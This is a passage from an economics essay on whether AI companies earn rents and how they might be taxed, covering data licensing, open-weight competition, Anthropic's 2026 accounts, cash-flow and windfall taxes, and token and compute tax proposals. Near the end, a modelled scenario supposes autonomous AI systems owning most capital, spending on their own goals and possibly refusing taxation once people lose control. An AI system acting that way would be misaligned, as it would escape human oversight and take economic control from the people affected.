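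Other courts may disagree. In the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour in a similar case but suggested that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI models can flood the market with competing text. If higher courts agree with him, archives will become much more valuable even if nothing new is added to them.

Some developers have bought licences, partly to avoid lawsuits and partly to get material that is hard to collect.

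| Deal | Reported payment |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit and several customers, 2024 | $203 million over two to three years |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, split between author and publisher |

News Corp's AI licensing deal is worth about $50 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of its revenue. Payment for old articles is mostly rent, since nobody wrote them in the hope of selling them to an AI company. But payment for next year's articles may help fund the reporting, so a lasting tax on all licence income would discourage some new work.

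### How far synthetic data can replace the real thing

A developer can also train on synthetic data, which a model or simulation generates. Korinek and Vipra describe this as replacing data with compute. This option limits what the owner of an archive can charge, because a developer that can generate equally useful data for $5 million will not pay $6 million for the archive.

In November 2024 many people in the industry worried about a "data wall", the point at which developers would run out of good text. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025) records Korinek's view that synthetic data, more efficient training and greater use of compute after training might get past it. A shortage of public text has not stopped progress since then. On a general index of capability from the research group Epoch AI, the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 129, and GPT-5.5,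 released in April 2026, scores 158. These scores do not show how much of the improvement came from synthetic data.

Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It works less well for facts about the world, because a model cannot generate the results of a medical trial that nobody ran. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models get worse when developers train each generation on the output of the last, although later work found that keeping the original human data in the training set prevents much of the decline. Synthetic data should therefore reduce the rent on ordinary text much more than the rent on unique records.

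### Is the public owed a share?

Many people think AI companies owe the public something for this data even if it has a low market price. The oldest version of the argument comes from Thomas Paine, who wrote in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the earth was originally common property. A farmer owns his improvements to a field but not the field itself, so he owes the rest of humanity a "ground rent". Paine proposed to collect it with a 10% tax on inherited property, and to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50.

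Applied to AI, the argument is that people who do intellectual work earn their living partly from knowledge that society built up together. AI companies turn that knowledge into machines that they own. If the machines replace most intellectual work, people lose the chance to earn from that knowledge, much as English commoners lost their grazing when landowners enclosed the fields. The companies should therefore compensate everyone.

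One weakness of the comparison with enclosure is that commoners could no longer use a field once it was fenced, while a writer still has her article after an AI company copies it. People stand to lose future wages instead, so their claim to compensation is strong only if AI makes them poorer. If it does, someone who had never posted anything online would have an equally good claim.

One version would charge developers for every gigabyte of training data and use the proceeds to fund a basic income. This would be a poor way to tax rent. The largest language dataset that Korinek and Vipra mention contained 1.87 trillion words, or about 11,000 gigabytes. To raise $1 billion from a single training run on it, the government would have to charge about $90,000 a gigabyte. The charge would be the same whether the text came from medical textbooks or spam, and whether the company was profitable or failing.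 Developers would respond by using less text and more synthetic data.

#### Data as labour

Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and others argue that supplying data is a kind of work, for which people should receive wages. Under their proposal, users would join unions that bargain with technology companies. If pay led people to supply more or better data, it would not be rent, and taxing it would reduce the supply. This applies to some training data, since developers already pay people to label examples and judge a model's answers. But a forum post from 2009 already exists, so paying its author for it now would be rent.

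Individual payments would also be tiny. Suppose data from a billion people is worth $10 billion a year to a developer, and that each doubling of the number of people raises the value by about 7%:

value = A × (number of people)^0.1

Here A is a constant. If one person withdraws her data, the developer loses about $1 a year. If it pays everyone that amount, it spends $1 billion and keeps $9 billion, although it would have nothing if everyone withdrew their data at once.

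This is a good argument for bargaining as a group, since a union could demand much more than the sum of its members' individual contributions. But even if the union won all $10 billion, each member would receive $10. The union would also have to decide whether to pay more for a surgeon's notes than for a stranger's holiday photographs, which would require expensive experiments on the model.

#### A tax on value drawn from the commons

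Under a recently proposed "presumptive commons-rent tax," the government would presume that part of the profit from a highly capable AI system comes from data the public created, and would tax that part without valuing each person's data. A company could reduce its bill by showing that it had licensed its data and that this data, rather than free public text, had produced the model's abilities. Independent auditors would check the evidence.

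For example, a company that earned $10 billion of rent in a year would owe tax on $5 billion if the presumed public share were 50%. If it could show that half of the relevant data came from licensed sources, the taxable amount would fall to $2.5 billion.

The tax avoids one of the main faults of a charge per gigabyte, because a company with no rent would owe nothing. It would also reward developers for keeping good records. But the 50% share is only a placeholder, and no experiment could settle it. A model needs data, compute and clever training methods, and would be useless if any one were missing, so there is no unique way to divide the credit among them. A developer that discovered a better training method might also pay more tax, because auditors could mistake its success for greater use of public data.

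The deduction for licensed data could also divert much of the money to publishers and social media platforms, which would collect the licence fees. At a 40% tax rate, the company in the example would save $1 billion by documenting half of its data, so it would pay up to that much for licences it did not otherwise need. If the goal is for the public to share in the rent, a tax on the whole rent would be simpler and would not require measuring where the rent came from.

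### How long a model keeps its lead

Model weights lose value very quickly. Otherwise, they might be a better source of rent than data, because developers own them outright and can keep them secret. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. The later models were also better, so the price of GPT-4's original quality fell even further. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

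Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that in October 2025 the best of these were about three months behind the best closed models on average. The average lag for the first months of 2026 was four months. The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cybersecurity.

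Whether a model earns any rent depends on how long it stays ahead of open equivalents. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until an open equivalent appears.

| Lead | Income above running costs | Left after development costs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| 7 months | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 24 months | $12 billion | $9 billion |

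When a developer's lead lasts four to seven months, nearly all its income from the model is quasi-rent that repays the cost of development. It would need a much longer lead, or much lower costs, to earn a large rent from one model.

Actual income does not stop so abruptly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% that quarter. Some customers stay out of habit or because changing suppliers takes work, and others will pay extra for the best model available.

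Measuring the lag in months can also hide how much better the best closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one index in June, matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then scored 60. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to keep trying to catch up with closed ones, and warns that a single number hides which skills they lag in. A company choosing a model to write software cares about the gap in programming, and a few points there may be worth far more than the money it would save by using the open model.

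### Copying a model through its answers

Secrecy protects a model's weights but not everything the model has learned. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of questions and trains another model to give similar answers, without needing to see the original weights.

This costs far less than training a leading model from scratch. At the price OpenAI charged in late 2024, about $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $10,000. The compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed how well the method can work by using about 800,000 examples from its R1 model to improve several much smaller ones.

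A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, and its maker still needs a reasonably good model to start from. Developers also hide their models' detailed reasoning, forbid distillation in their terms of service and block accounts that seem to be doing it. These defences are imperfect because rivals can query a model just as customers do. Distillation therefore shortens a developer's lead but doesn't put the imitator ahead. A developer could protect its lead by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling access.

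### Why scale could still produce a monopoly

Korinek and Vipra explain how the industry could become a monopoly even though individual models lose their value. Training a model is a huge fixed cost, while answering one more question costs little. The company with the most customers can spread the fixed cost over more sales, and it can use the same model for many tasks. Suppose the market yields $60 billion a year above running costs. If staying at the frontier costs each company $10 billion a year, the market can support at most six companies. If that cost rises to $30 billion and the market doesn't grow, it can support only two.

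A leader could also pull away from its rivals by using its own AI to build better AI. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Each success makes the next one easier, so a small lead could turn into a large one.

Yet in November 2024 they found intense competition. A year earlier, their first draft had described GPT-4 as far ahead. By the time they revised it, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, and people comparing answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

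If two companies sell equally good products, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. At that price, neither company can recover what it spent on training. Some companies will eventually run out of money or merge, and the survivors can raise prices. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through such a shake-out. The hope of later profits attracted so many companies in the first place, so some of the survivors' profit is quasi-rent, as in the example of the five AI developers.

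When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for leading models had been roughly tripling each year. Two years later, the market has grown faster than that. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026. Anthropic is only one company, and some of its growth came at rivals' expense, but it helps to explain why rising costs have not yet left just one company in the market. Even if only two or three remain, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cautions that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. Two companies with equally good models may still compete hard on price.

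### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
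| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The adjusted margin is higher because it also leaves out shares given to employees, which are a real cost of keeping them. (The company's much larger net losses, including $23.3 billion in the third quarter, came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

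Anthropic may still earn rent, even though its 8% margin is modest next to Nvidia's. A company that spends heavily on its next model can report a loss while its current one is very profitable. Some of the rent may also go to other people before it shows up as profit. Anthropic mainly blamed the loss on compute it had bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. The owners of scarce chips were therefore collecting some of what customers paid for AI. Leading researchers also collect some, because few people have their skills and it takes years to train more. Income tax already applies to their pay.

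The accounts show a small effect from competition. Discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, while total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

Investors expect far larger profits. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The price formula for land gives a rough estimate of the profits needed to justify that valuation. If investors want a 10% return and expect profits to grow by 5% a year forever, they will pay 20 times annual profit, so the valuation implies profits equivalent to $75 billion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue in the third quarter was equivalent to only $68 billion a year.

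Anthropic had raised only about $141 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The remaining $1.36 trillion of its value mostly reflects expected future income above a normal return on that money. Some of that income will compensate earlier investors for the risk they took. As with land, an unexpected tax on the rest would fall on whoever owned the shares when the government announced it.

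### Which rents might last

A single model's weights are unlikely to earn a lasting rent as long as open-weight models catch up within months. A developer that always has the next model first could earn one, even if each model keeps its lead only briefly. The rent would then come from the company's research, compute and customers, rather than from any one model's weights. A government should therefore tax the company's profit above a normal return, not the weights, which the company could also move to a low-tax country.

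Such a rent is most likely to arise through the intelligence feedback loop. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A developer would say this if it thought the winner could pull far ahead. But if several developers succeed at about the same time, they may compete with better models, and customers will get most of the benefit.

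The end of the chip shortage would be a useful test for rent, because developers would then pay less for compute. If they lowered their prices by a similar amount, competition would be working and there would be little rent to tax. If their margins rose and stayed high for several years, even after deducting the costs of research and employees' shares, and well-funded rivals tried and failed to catch up, the extra profit would probably be rent. Earlier signs of rent would be a growing gap between closed and open-weight models on tasks that customers pay for, and an end to the fall in the price of a given capability.

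Licence renewals would be the best evidence of whether data earns a rent. An archive whose owner can charge more at each renewal, even as synthetic data improves, probably contains something irreplaceable. Prices for ordinary text should fall unless the courts require developers to pay for it. If they do, the rent would last as long as that requirement, and Parliament or Congress could change its size more easily by amending copyright law than by taxing it.

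## Taxing profit above the normal return

A tax office cannot tell from a successful AI company's accounts how much of its profit is rent, but it does not need to know this to levy a cash-flow tax. This is a profit tax under which companies deduct investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. The government in effect pays a share of the cost of every project and takes the same share of the returns, so a project that earns exactly the normal return bears no net tax.

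### The government as a silent partner

The five developers in the earlier example each invest 10 billion in an approach with a one-in-five chance of earning 60 billion after one year. Investors require a 10% return. A 50% cash-flow tax would work as follows.

1. Each developer deducts its 10 billion at once. It has no income yet, so the government sends it 5 billion in cash.
2. A year later, four developers have failed. They owe nothing and keep the 5 billion.
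3. The fifth receives 60 billion and pays 30 billion in tax.

Without the tax, each project's expected receipts of 12 billion are worth 10.91 billion today, so its expected net present value (receipts at today's value, minus cost) is 0.91 billion. With the tax, a developer puts in 5 billion of its own money and expects to keep 6 billion, worth 5.45 billion today. The net present value falls to 0.45 billion but stays positive, so all five still invest. At a 90% tax rate, it would still be positive, at 0.09 billion.

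The government pays out 25 billion and collects 30 billion a year later. It needed 27.5 billion to earn a normal return, so it gains 2.5 billion above that, which is half of the 5 billion of true rent. It did not have to know the odds or the number of failures to tax this rent.

The result depends on the refunds.

| | Developer's own money (billion) | Winner keeps (billion) | Expected net present value (billion) |
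|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 60 | 0.91 |
| 50% cash-flow tax with refunds | 5 | 30 | 0.45 |
| 50% tax on the winner's profit, no refunds | 10 | 35 | −3.64 |

Most countries let a company carry a loss forward and deduct it from later profits, but a developer that has closed has no later profits. A tax without refunds also favours large companies. Google can deduct the full loss on a failed AI project from its advertising income, while a start-up that closes after the same project fails gets no relief.

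Korinek and Lockwood accept that a cash-flow tax falls only on rent in theory, but warn that treating losses like gains, by paying cash refunds on them, is difficult in practice. Refunds attract people who invent expenses to claim them. A finance minister would also have to defend sending 20 billion to four companies that had produced nothing.

Investors must also trust the rate to stay the same. A developer would not start if it feared that the government would refund costs at 50% and then tax receipts at 60%. It would put in 5 billion and expect to keep 4.8 billion later, a loss of 0.64 billion in present value.

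### Allowances for shareholders' money

An allowance for corporate equity gives the same relief more slowly. The company writes off its equipment over several years, as under an ordinary profit tax, and each year it also deducts a normal return on the shareholders' money not yet written off. If shareholders put 100 million into a data centre and the normal return is 8%, the company deducts 8 million in the first year on top of depreciation. Because interest on loans is already deductible, adding a deduction for equity means the company no longer saves tax by borrowing. If losses eventually get full relief with interest, the deductions are worth as much today as an immediate write-off.

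Several European countries adopted such an allowance and later repealed it. Croatia had one from 1994 to 2000, then replaced it with a lower tax rate. Belgium introduced one in 2006, and multinational groups soon began putting equity into Belgian subsidiaries that lent the money to affiliates abroad. The subsidiaries claimed the allowance in Belgium while the affiliates deducted the interest elsewhere. Belgium narrowed the allowance in 2018 and abolished it in 2023. Italy ended its allowance in 2024, in a reform that also cut personal income tax.

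A government could close the Belgian loophole by denying the allowance on money that a company lends to its affiliates. The budget problem is harder to fix. The revenue lost to an allowance shows up every year, while the investment it protects is hard to see, so the allowance is easy to cut when a government needs money.

### Windfall taxes and where to put the threshold

A windfall profits tax applies to profit above a set threshold, often for a limited time and in one industry. It is simpler than a cash-flow tax because it needs no refunds, but how well it works depends on the threshold.

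In 2022 the European Union told its members to tax fossil fuel companies at a rate of at least 33% on any profit more than 20% above their 2018 to 2021 average. If a company had lost money on average in those years, its average was treated as zero. This would be a poor way to tax AI companies. A developer that had lost money on research during the base years would have its whole first profit taxed as a windfall, although part of it only made up for those losses. The rule would also miss a company that had earned a large monopoly profit throughout the base years, which would owe nothing if its profit stayed at the same level.

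A threshold based on the rate of return avoids this but penalises volatile industries. Suppose the tax applies to annual returns above 10%. A company that earns 8% every year pays nothing. One that alternates between a loss of 10% and a gain of 26% also averages 8%, but pays tax on 16 percentage points of its return every second year. Memory chip makers such as SK hynix are much more like the second company.

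As with a one-off tax on existing chips, investors must believe the government will not repeat a windfall tax. Britain's recent experience suggests how hard that is to promise. Investors in other industries will have seen the government introduce an extra 25% tax on oil and gas profits in May 2022, raise it to 35% and then 38%, and move the end date from 2025 to 2030.

A tax's name can also mislead. From 1980 to 1988, the United States had a "windfall profit tax" on oil that taxed part of the price of each barrel, so a producer could owe it without making a profit. Salvatore Lazzari of the Congressional Research Service later estimated that the tax had reduced domestic oil production by 1% to 8%.

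### Norway's oil and salmon

Norway taxes oil and gas profits at 78%, made up of the ordinary 22% company tax and a special tax that adds 56 points. Since 2022 the special tax has worked as a cash-flow tax. Companies deduct their investment immediately, and the government pays out the tax value of their losses. The government had already refunded the tax value of exploration losses since 2005, which helped small companies without other income start looking for oil.

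A pure cash-flow tax offers an answer to Caplan's objection that taxing discovered oil stops people from searching. In his example, a company spends $900,000 to find oil worth $1 million. If the tax rate is 78%, the government refunds 78% of the search cost, so the company spends $198,000 of its own money. It keeps $220,000 of the oil's value after tax, so it still gains $22,000.

The Norwegian state's net cash flow from oil and gas, including income from its own stakes, was more than 1,200 billion kroner in 2022, when gas prices were extremely high, and about 700 billion in 2024. The money goes into the national wealth fund. Companies still invested roughly 250 billion kroner in 2024, which is strong evidence that some will invest at a tax rate near 80%. High prices and a temporary tax break in 2020 account for some of that investment, so the tax may still reduce investment.

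The salmon tax had a rougher start. Salmon farms need sheltered water and a licence, and the government limits the number of licences, so the farms earn rent. In September 2022 the government proposed a 40% tax on that rent. Shares in SalMar, a large producer, fell by about 30% in a day as the expected tax was capitalised into their price, and several producers suspended investments. Parliament approved a rate of 25% in May 2023, on top of the ordinary company tax and backdated to January. The suspended investments are weak evidence of the tax's lasting effect, because the companies had an incentive to protest while parliament was still deciding the rate. Some owners did have the same good complaint as recent buyers of land, because they had paid full price for licences that the state had once issued for little or nothing.

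Norway shows that a high rent tax can coexist with heavy investment, but a government could not simply copy its rate for AI. Unlike an oil field or a fjord, an AI company's patents and reported profit can move abroad. Even a rent tax on an immobile resource can fail politically, as when Australia repealed its mining rent tax after two years.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

No national government seems to have formally proposed a cash-flow or excess-profits tax on AI or chip companies. In May 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that many countries were interested in taxing AI but unsure what to tax. A month earlier, OpenAI had suggested that governments consider higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains.

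The nearest American proposal is the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced in September 2026, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the bill would tax AI companies' "excess profits", digital advertising and the use of AI, and spend the money on workers. The bill had no co-sponsors, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes might raise. The definition of "excess" will determine whether the profits tax would fall on rents or penalize successful risk-taking.

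Others mention the idea without proposing a design. Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* lists taxes on AI companies' windfall profits among the current proposals, and Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) includes a windfall profits tax as number 23.

### What American companies can already deduct

The United States already has half of a cash-flow tax. Companies can deduct the full cost of equipment, including chips and servers, in the year they buy it. This rule, known as 100% bonus depreciation or full expensing, became permanent in 2025. But companies can also deduct interest, which a cash-flow tax would not allow, and the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy.

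Suppose a company can borrow at 8% and wants to buy a machine for 100 that will last one year. Without tax, the machine has to earn 108 to break even. The federal tax rate is 21%, so an immediate write-off saves 21 and the company needs to borrow only 79. If the machine earns 106.32, the company deducts 6.32 of interest, pays tax of 21 on the remaining 100, and has 85.32 left, which is what it owes the bank. The company therefore breaks even on a machine that would have lost money without any tax.

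| Tax rule | Machine bought with a loan must earn | Machine bought with shareholders' money must earn |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 108 | 108 |
| Immediate write-off, interest deductible | 106.32 | 108 |
| Immediate write-off, interest not deductible (cash-flow tax) | 108 | 108 |
| Write-off as the machine wears out, interest deductible | 108 | 110.13 |

The second row describes the present American rules, except that the law generally caps interest deductions at 30% of a company's adjusted earnings, so heavy borrowers cannot deduct all their interest. Raising the tax rate without changing those rules would increase the subsidy. At a 50% rate, the machine bought with a loan would have to earn only 104.

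### Denying fast write-offs to data centres

Two Democratic senators want to move data centres from the second row of the table to the last. In July 2026 Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres. It covers any data centre that devotes at least 20% of its use to AI, unless the building has one of the two highest ratings under a green building standard (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*). In August Ron Wyden proposed denying bonus depreciation to new data centres and adding a tax on operators' gross receipts, in a white paper published through Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee (2026).

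Denying the write-off for a data centre that a company builds with shareholders' money moves the tax away from a rent tax. The company would have to earn more than the normal return before tax to earn the normal return after it, so some projects that were barely worth building would no longer be worthwhile. If the company borrows the money instead, denying the write-off removes a subsidy. Keeping the write-off and ending the interest deduction would make the tax a rent tax in both cases.

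The change would be small for any one chip. A company that buys a chip and its share of a server for $58,000 now saves $12,180 in tax immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would be worth about $10,330 at 9% interest. Losing the immediate deduction would therefore cost the company about $1,850, or 3% of the price. Hardly any buyers would have cancelled an order over that during the autumn shortage, but customers would eventually pay it, as they would any lasting tax on chips.

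Denial also wouldn't raise much money for long. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours full expensing, estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Revenue would start at $6.9 billion in 2027 and turn negative by 2034, because a company that deducts less today deducts more later. Allowing for a slightly smaller economy lowers the ten-year total to $18.2 billion. The estimate depends on guesses about how many data centres would qualify, and it runs from $17.5 billion in the low case to about $46.5 billion in the high case.

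#### The case for denial

Supporters have reasons that don't depend on the theory of rent. In *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*, Becker (2026) reports Wyden's argument that the construction boom shows technology companies do not need the help. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies* also calls for an end to bonus depreciation for data centre equipment. Some opponents of new AI taxes agree that the industry would manage without subsidies. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, quotes Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who predicted that "these data centers will be built without all the subsidies", though he was discussing public support for the industry in general.

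In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) argue that fast write-offs favour machines over workers. A company that pays an employee $500,000 over ten years deducts her wages over the same period, but if it buys a $500,000 machine with a ten-year loan, it deducts the whole price in the first year. They add that combining immediate write-offs with interest deductions creates tax shelters, as even many supporters of immediate write-offs accept.

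This is a strong argument against combining the write-off with a deduction for interest, but a weaker one against the write-off alone. A company that pays cash for a machine deducts the money when it spends it, just as it does with wages. The advantage in the example comes from deducting borrowed money before repaying it. A cash-flow tax would remove that advantage by ending the deduction for interest.

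Ramzanali cites low effective federal tax rates for the largest builders in 2025: 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the official 21%. A cash-flow tax would also produce some of this shortfall during a building boom, because the government would contribute to the investment first and collect later. Low payments would be more worrying if they continued after the boom or came from moving profits abroad.

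Lautz and colleagues reply that existing taxes on profits, capital gains and property are likely to reach any unusually high returns from AI. This is true, but the federal tax on company profits takes at most 21% of the rent, far less than a rent tax could take without discouraging investment. A government that wanted more of the rent would do better to keep the immediate write-off, end the interest deduction and refund losses before raising the rate, because raising the rate first would increase the subsidy for borrowing.

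### How much of a profit tax do workers pay?

Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch found in *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2018) that workers bear about half of a local profit tax in Germany. German municipalities set their own rates, so the researchers could compare 6,800 tax changes over 20 years with wage records. Low-skilled, young and female employees lost the most. The effect also depended on how companies set wages and how easily they could shift profits elsewhere.

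The German tax falls on the normal return as well as on rent. It can lower wages partly by discouraging investment, which leaves workers with less equipment and makes them less productive. A cash-flow tax would not discourage investment, but it might still affect pay where employees share in a company's profits. In a simple bargaining model it would not, because wages are deductible. At a 50% rate, each extra dollar of wages costs the owners only 50 cents, which offsets the smaller profit left to bargain over. But if pay follows profit after tax, employees lose along with the owners. AI researchers who receive much of their pay in shares would certainly lose from an unexpected tax, though few people would consider protecting them a goal of tax policy.

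The estimate of half is therefore probably too high for a well-designed rent tax, but it is plausible for a badly designed one, such as a windfall tax with a low threshold.

### When the normal return becomes a target

Korinek and Lockwood generally advise against taxing the normal return, but reverse this advice for a later stage in which autonomous AI systems own most capital and use most output for their own purposes. People would then have little labour income or consumption left to tax. The same could happen if a few human owners had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income.

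In their model, an AI system owns all the capital and spends part of each year's output on its own goals. The government takes a share τ of what remains, people live on that revenue, and the AI system reinvests the rest. A higher tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital they will tax later. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. If people value next year's welfare at β times this year's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the best rate is

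τ = 1 − β

With a standard value of 0.96 for β, the rate is 4%. It does not depend on how productive the AI system is. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer and less in need of the money, and the two effects cancel out.

They do not cancel if people are less willing to give up consumption now for more later. The general formula is

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

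where σ measures that willingness and G is the factor by which capital would grow in a year without the tax, after the AI system's own spending. With σ at 0.5 and growth of 20%, the rate rises to about 11%. The table starts with capital of 100 and shows what people would receive.

| Tax rate | First year | Ten years later | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 19.8 | 81.3 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 25.5 | 49.2 |

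Both rates are heavier than they look, because they apply to the whole stock of capital and not only to the year's income. The 4% tax takes about a quarter of each year's growth and the 11% tax about two thirds. Korinek and Lockwood would add a separate tax on any rent, at a rate that could approach 100%. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which Brookings' *Future tax policy* discloses, noting that the company had no input into the analysis.)

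In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) thinks that taxing capital would depart less from past practice than Korinek and Lockwood suggest, since most countries already tax dividends, interest and company profits. He argues that if people still controlled the AI systems, output would be so abundant that some lost investment would hardly matter, and the tax would help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He also asks why the AI systems would allow the tax if people did not control them. The model assumes that they would pay and could not move their capital out of reach. The 4% and 11% rates are therefore useful only if people can still enforce tax law after AI systems have taken over most of the economy.

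## Taxing compute, tokens and AI revenue, and who pays

A cash-flow tax requires an accurate measure of profit, and a growing AI company may report no profit for years. Many recent proposals would instead tax chips, sales, or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which are easier to measure. These taxes apply whether or not a company earns any rent, and customers are likely to pay most of the tax.

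### Compute taxes

A compute tax can apply to chips or to the work they do. In the first version, the owner of a data centre would pay a yearly percentage of the value of its chips. In the second, it would pay for each hour of processing or each calculation. Supporters have not agreed on a version or a rate.

Both versions need a legal definition of taxable compute. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, points out that the same kind of chip can train a language model or render a video game. Companies could escape a narrow definition by relabeling their work, while a broad one would cover everything with a processor.

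Some lawmakers tax electricity instead because it is easier to measure. In 2026, Virginia approved the first statewide American tax on data centres' electricity use, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). The Congressional Record lists a bill that would create a federal tax. But an electricity meter cannot distinguish power used for AI from power used for email or video streaming.

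### Token and revenue taxes

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) contains the most detailed design for a token tax. The AI company would pay a percentage of each customer's bill (10% in the paper's example) to the government of the country where the customer uses the model. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay, and only on sales to final consumers. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens.

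A government that taxes AI services as a percentage of the bill mainly needs billing records. It needs token counts only when there is no reliable price, for example when a company gives tokens away or uses them itself. Albrecht says a token tax that exempts business use amounts to an ordinary sales tax on consumer AI services.

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). A company would pay the higher of two amounts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these would start at 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with affiliates. According to PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the bill covers companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large models, with exceptions for some research and non-profit uses.

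A developer will usually owe the amount given by the revenue calculation, which would be $300 million on $10 billion of AI sales. The token calculation would give a higher amount only if that developer's tokens were worth more than $15 billion, which could happen if it gave many away or used its own models heavily.

Both rates would rise if unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, went above 5%. The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that a company deploying an open-weight model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That test would be hard to apply to a company that hires fewer people than it otherwise would.

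Other lawmakers would tax revenue alone. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has drafted a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, as Kumaresan (2026) reports in *AI Tax Coming?*. Non-deductible means a company could not subtract the tax when calculating its taxable profit.

### Loudoun County's equipment tax

Loudoun County in Virginia already taxes AI hardware through its ordinary property tax on business equipment. The tax adviser DMA says owners file a return each year. The rate is $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and Blue Ridge Leader reports that it will stay at that level through 2027.

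The tax on any one chip is small. Suppose the county values a computer at 50% of its cost in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth. If a chip and its share of a server together cost $58,000, the owner would pay $1,204 in the first year and $241 in the fifth. The five-year total of about $3,610 averages 8 cents an hour, compared with a user cost of $2.86 an hour.

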